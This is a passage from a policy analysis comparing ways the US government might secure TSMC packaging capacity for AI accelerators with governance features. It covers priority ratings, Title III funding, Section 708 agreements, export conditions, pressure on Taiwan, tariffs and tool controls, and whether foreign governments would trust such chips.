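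Defenders of the priority power point out that most ratings are routine. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from 2018 to 2024, or about 360,000 a year, according to GAO figures cited by Haynes Boone. Few of them led to public disputes. Agencies can also issue many ratings in an emergency without much controversy. After the 2017 hurricanes, FEMA issued 515 rated contracts and orders in about three months for work such as housing and electrical repairs.

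The defenders are probably right about the typical rated order, which goes to a company that expects defense work and often has room for it. But the total number of rated orders is weak evidence about a CoWoS plant already running at capacity, because it includes orders that displaced nothing along with the few that stopped a commercial production line. Schadlow found no comprehensive list of the Act's uses, and government reports mostly count contracts and spending. Without records of which customers waited and for how long, neither side can show how much displacement a typical rating causes.

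## Could purchases, agreements or trade pressure secure the same capacity?

For chips packaged in Taiwan, payments and export rules look more promising than a priority rating. The government can pay a designer that already holds production slots there, or make a governance feature a condition of selling chips abroad. Trade pressure on Taiwan could be more forceful than either, but it would endanger the supply it was meant to secure. The choice of method also affects whether other countries would trust the chips.

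### Paying for capacity

The simplest alternative is to pay more. If the agency offered Nvidia 10% above the usual $40,000 for each of the 100,000 accelerators, the premium would total $400 million. Nvidia could fill the order from its own production slots in Taiwan, where a rating has no legal force.

Getting those slots for a smaller designer would cost far more. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so giving up the slots for 100,000 accelerators would cost it roughly $3 billion in gross profit. It would presumably want at least that much in compensation, and TSMC would also have to agree to the transfer. Under a rating, the government would pay none of this, because the delayed customers normally bear the loss.

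Title III of the Defense Production Act is meant for capacity that doesn't exist yet. Section 303 lets the President pay for goods, promise to buy them later, or subsidise their production. A prepayment gives a company cash to build a production line, while a purchase commitment guarantees it a buyer, which makes borrowing easier.

If the government promised to buy whatever a new American line couldn't sell, up to 1,100 packaging wafers a month for three years, it would pay at most about $400 million at an assumed $10,000 per wafer. If the AI boom continued, commercial customers would buy the output and the government might pay almost nothing. But in a shortage nothing would be left unsold, so the contract would also need to give the agency a right to claim production slots at short notice.

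Title III incentives can't go to TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service explains that only "domestic sources" can receive them. These are mainly American and Canadian businesses, though British and Australian ones sometimes qualify. For critical technology, the Act's definition also says such a business must buy substantially all of its components from other domestic sources. A company making accelerators with Korean memory would have trouble meeting that test, so a contract for wafers or packaging capacity would be safer than one for finished accelerators.

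There is a small precedent for funding packaging under Title III. In March 2023 President Biden determined that printed circuit boards and advanced packaging qualified, and his administration planned to spend $50 million on them.

Congress put $1 billion into the Act's fund in July 2025, available until 30 September 2027. The law doesn't restrict the money to energy, but the administration has mostly spent it on energy, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The awards in that article, for coal plants, a coal export terminal, a gas pipeline and power lines, total up to $590 million, not counting a Texas refinery for which officials hadn't announced an amount. The remaining $410 million or less would buy about 10,000 accelerators, a tenth of the example order.

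The Pentagon asked for far more for fiscal 2027, about $30.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The largest items it lists are chemicals, minerals and missiles. If Congress granted the whole request, the example order would take 13% of it.

Two other rules make a large chip purchase difficult:

- Spending more than $50 million on one industrial shortfall requires an act of Congress. The President can waive this in a national emergency, or by determining that a shortfall would severely impair national defense. Presidents have used the waiver fairly often, including for energy projects in April 2026.
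- The fund can carry over only $750 million of unspent money from one year to the next, so an agency couldn't save up for a $4 billion order.

H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the Act, would raise the carryover limit to $2 billion. It would remove both the need for an act of Congress and the waiver, leaving only a duty to notify committees about spending above $100 million. It would also regulate share purchases, a newer method, and keep stakes below 15%. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon used section 303 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. As with the government's stake in Intel, owning part of a packaging company wouldn't by itself secure any slots.

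Title III is too slow for an order in 2026. Customers have already claimed the first phase of Amkor's Arizona plant, which opens in 2028, and any line the government paid for now would probably open later. Title III is much better suited to a governance-equipped chip that won't be ready until 2029.

### Letting competitors share the burden

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could make room for the example order with little pain if each gave up a few slots. On the earlier estimates of their packaging capacity, each would give up just under 1%:

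| Designer | Estimated packaging wafers a month | Contribution to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 84,000 | 767 |
| Broadcom | 21,000 | 192 |
| AMD | 15,400 | 141 |
| **Total** | **120,400** | **1,100** |

Section 708 of the Act gives competitors a legal way to divide up production. If they met privately to do so, they would risk prosecution under antitrust law. The President must first find that conditions may directly threaten the national defense or its preparedness programmes. Officials then chair meetings with the companies, usually in public. After consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose.

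A company that keeps to a Section 708 agreement can use that as a defense in an antitrust case. It also has a defense against a breach-of-contract claim if the breach was caused mainly by what it did under the agreement during an emergency. Section 708 is exempt from the Act's expiry date, so the government could still use it if Congress let the priority powers lapse.

Shipping companies have long had agreements of this kind to supply vessels to the military in wartime. In 2020 FEMA used one to let medical suppliers share information and coordinate deliveries. FEMA held the public meeting in May and the agreement took effect in August, about five months after the President declared a national emergency over COVID-19. A chip agreement might take about as long, since the companies would have to reveal closely guarded production plans, at least to officials.

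An agreement can include TSMC and SK Hynix, whose Asian operations a rating can't compel. But no company has to join, and the antitrust defense works only in American courts. South Korea, Taiwan, the European Union and China have their own competition laws. China's regulator announced in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law in connection with an earlier acquisition, and an agreement to favor chips for the American government would give that regulator another reason to investigate.

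The memory makers would probably take the legal risk seriously. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, agreed to pay American fines of $300 million and $185 million for fixing memory prices.

Section 708 may be more useful for agreeing on a design than for securing production slots. Designers could agree on one way to connect a guarantee processor to their accelerators, so that the same processor would work with all the accelerators. Companies often set technical standards together without special protection, but Section 708's protection would help if they also wanted to agree on when to stop selling chips without the connection.

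### Making the feature a condition of export

An export rule requires a chip designer that wants to sell abroad to equip the chips it is already making with governance features, using production slots it already holds. This doesn't move any order up the queue and displaces almost no commercial production, and the government doesn't have to buy the chips.

Export rules also cover chips made in Taiwan with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that a recent revision kept this rule's worldwide scope for advanced AI chips. After the United States restricted Nvidia's A100 chip in 2022, Nvidia redesigned it within months and offered Chinese customers the A800, which had slower connections between chips. But slowing down an existing feature is much easier than adding a secure new one.

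The Chip Security Act, a bill on detecting diverted exports, was not law as of 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to the Office of Representative Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. In July, the Senate's package of agreed changes to the annual defense bill was due to include it, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026).

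The House passed its defense bill that month, mostly on party lines, while the Senate's was stuck, as Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for including a group of chip bills in the final defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

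The bill would do little for the stronger kind of governance-equipped chip, at least at first. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the House defense bill in June. It would give Commerce a year to require a basic mechanism, such as audits or timed location checks. Nothing in it directs Commerce to require any of the following:

- a kill switch or other mechanism that may hinder how the chip works
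- location checks that need physical changes to the hardware
- anything from a foundry that only makes chips to other companies' designs
- anything for chips inside the United States

The amendment doesn't forbid Commerce to do these things under other laws. It also includes a second stage, in which Commerce would study stronger features for up to two years and could then take up to two more to require them. Rehman complains that this could postpone better mechanisms until about four years after the bill becomes law. If Congress passed it this month, that would be December 2030. New logic on an accelerator's die couldn't be ready for production before February 2029 anyway, so the long deadline might delay that design less than it seems.

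Excluding chips in the United States is a more serious weakness, since many of the largest AI data centers are there and a treaty partner would want to verify those first. Newsroom America reports that Representative Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify that licence before it could connect. That sounds much closer to an embedded off-switch, though he hasn't published the bill's text.

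The existing bill would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce would need ten more employees and $12 million through 2031. This leaves out most of what designers would spend, because CBO doesn't count new conditions on an export licence as a mandate.

**Commerce's November rule.** Commerce has meanwhile made access to chips harder without asking for new features. Its rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster describes three main restrictions:

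- Exporters need a licence for chips going to data centers that provide large amounts of computing to companies with Chinese headquarters. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100s.
- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.
- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer isn't a restricted AI chip.

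None of these requires a governance feature on the chip, but the rule could encourage designers to add one. Huizenga's amendment calls for Commerce to consider easier exports for chips with security mechanisms. Before November, such an offer was worth little for sales to a country like Malaysia. Now Nvidia could gain faster access to five sizeable markets by adding a feature, which would give it a commercial reason to use its own packaging slots for the equipped chips.

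If the requirements were too burdensome, foreign buyers might choose chips from companies such as China's Huawei. The amendment would let Commerce waive the requirements when they unduly burden American competitiveness. A waiver would protect sales, but the chips sold under it would lack the feature, which would leave gaps in verification.

### Asking Taiwan for priority

A request to Taiwan's government could bring results within weeks, as the 2021 request for car chips did. TSMC might not have to take packaging slots from other customers, because its plan to double CoWoS capacity by 2028 raises monthly capacity by at least 5,400 wafers each month. The example order needs 1,100, or about six days' worth of that growth. Customers have already claimed much of the new capacity, but reserving a small part of a future expansion would disrupt them less than cancelling slots due next month.

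The United States and Taiwan have a trade agreement that covers chips, but its published terms reward investment and don't set the order in which TSMC serves its customers. Under the January 2026 deal, the general American tariff is 15%, and Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States. While a company is building chip capacity in the United States, it may import up to two and a half times the planned capacity without paying special chip tariffs. If TSMC were building a line for 20,000 wafers a month, it could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month free of those tariffs.

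The agreement seems to have influenced where TSMC builds. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits it for TSMC's July decision to expand its American plans. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce another $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). Negotiators could get priority the same way, for example by letting TSMC import more chips duty-free if it reserved packaging slots for American government orders. This would cost little, and TSMC could agree to it as a business deal.

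Taiwan might first want the United States to stop reopening the tariff question, because a government that has to keep defending one agreement has less reason to offer concessions in another. In July Washington imposed a 10% tariff on some Taiwanese goods and made the final rate depend on an investigation into alleged excess manufacturing capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). In late November President Trump proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners. Taiwan's government said it still expected the agreed 15% to hold, according to a Thai-language report by RYT9 (2026).

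The United States could also use arms sales as pressure. *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026) reports that President Trump had $11 billion of arms for Taiwan on hold when he met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in May. Taiwan might well give up some packaging slots to get the arms released. But openly trading weapons for chips would anger Beijing and suggest to the Taiwanese that American protection depends on meeting Washington's latest commercial demand.

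### Tariffs and tool controls

Threatening higher chip tariffs would put little pressure on TSMC, because American importers pay the tariffs. A 25% tariff on a $40,000 accelerator adds $10,000 to the cost of importing it. Nvidia and its customers have no other foundry that could replace TSMC, so they would probably pay most of the tariff. The government would be raising the price of AI computing in the United States to get 1% of TSMC's packaging capacity.

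However, a tariff can change the route that chips take. Shalev relays a New York Times report that H200 accelerators assembled in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. That stop would also be a convenient place to inspect the chips or install new firmware. A rated order might also be used to obtain them while they are there, though they don't have the stronger governance features.

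Controls on American chipmaking tools would be much more powerful. In 2020 the United States used TSMC's dependence on these tools to stop it from making chips for Huawei, which provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC took no new Huawei orders after May and stopped deliveries in September.

That case is the best evidence that Washington can influence who gets TSMC's wafers, but it doesn't show that Washington can make TSMC prioritize a customer, only that it can block one. Commerce could try to go further by approving tool exports only if TSMC gave government orders priority. This would be a new use of export controls, and a foundry or a tool company might challenge it.

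The threat would also be hard to carry out. Without spare parts, TSMC's lines would gradually slow, including the ones making the government's accelerators and almost everyone else's. American toolmakers would lose one of their largest customers, and TSMC would have a strong reason to replace American machines with Japanese and European ones wherever it could. Since both sides would know this, TSMC might not believe the threat.

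### Would other countries trust the chips?

In an AI agreement, each country would have to trust the chips in its own data centers and those in the other country's. China would worry that governance-equipped chips in its own data centers could spy on it or shut down on an American command. It would also worry that chips in American data centers might falsely report that American companies were obeying the limits. Letting China inspect the chips in its own data centers wouldn't resolve its doubts about the ones in America.

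China has already shown how it might react. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, its chip for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The Chip Security Act had been introduced that May, so a proposal was enough to raise suspicion. Within weeks Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

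Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, opposed any kill switch, arguing that hackers could find and use any built-in control. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that let the government recover keys and turned out to have security flaws. He distinguished hardware controls from optional software that the user controls, like a phone's tracking feature.

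That distinction has since become harder to maintain. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips, but now requires overseas neoclouds to use it. A foreign government could reasonably wonder whether other optional features would become compulsory. Reber's security argument is also strong against a secret control with one key, but weaker against an open design that outsiders have tested.

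A priority rating would add to the suspicion, because every rated order must include a statement that it is for national defense use. The Pentagon is the most likely agency to place one and probably the buyer China would trust least. Title III has a similar problem, since the President must determine that the goods are essential to national defense. Export conditions are openly aimed at keeping chips from China. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the November rule, describes its purpose as protecting "sensitive American technology".

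An ordinary commercial purchase would raise fewer of these concerns, especially if several governments bought the chips jointly and all had a say in the design. The parties would still need to check the chips. If 1% of a batch contained a hidden change that inspectors could recognise, testing 300 chips at random would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the tests destroyed the chips, this would cost $12 million at $40,000 per chip. A backdoor in the shared design would be in every chip, so testing more chips wouldn't help if inspectors couldn't recognise it among billions of transistors.

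A separate guarantee processor is easier to trust because it is simpler and doesn't need a leading node. Each country could make its own, and every server could carry one from each side. A false report would then require both processors to fail or both governments to cheat, so neither side would have to trust a chip made under the other's defense orders.

Off-switches raise a harder question of who signs the licences that keep the chips running. If both governments must sign each renewal, either can shut down the other's data centers by refusing. If one signature is enough, neither government can force a shutdown, but one that breaks the agreement can keep its own chips running. No manufacturing method solves this problem. A country that feared a shutdown might instead accept chips that only report what they do.

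### The methods compared

The table compares these methods for the example order of 100,000 accelerators. The speeds are estimates and exclude chip design time.

| Method | Reach | Speed | Cost | Acceptability abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rating | Plants in the United States; possibly an American designer's slots in Taiwan | Weeks, once an agency has authority | Normal price; delayed customers bear the loss | Poor for a treaty, because the order declares a defense purpose |
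| Premium to a designer | Wherever the designer holds slots, including Taiwan | Weeks to months | About $400 million at 10% | Good, especially for a joint purchase |
| Title III commitment | Mainly the United States and Canada | Probably after 2028 for new packaging | Up to $400 million in the packaging example | Fair, but also tied to defense |
| Section 708 agreement | Any company that volunteers | About five months | Little public money | Mixed; foreign antitrust law still applies |
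| Export condition | Exported chips, wherever they are made; not American data centers | One year for basic features, up to four for stronger ones | $12 million for the government, plus designers' costs | Poor in China; better where it makes licences easier |
| Request to Taiwan | TSMC's Taiwanese plants, if it cooperates | Weeks to months | Low, perhaps a tariff concession | Good in Taiwan if quiet; Beijing may object |
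| Higher chip tariffs | American importers; TSMC only indirectly | Months | $10,000 per accelerator at 25% | Poor in Taiwan |
| Tool controls | TSMC and most other advanced foundries | Days to impose, months to take full effect | Possible loss of chip production worldwide | Very poor almost everywhere |
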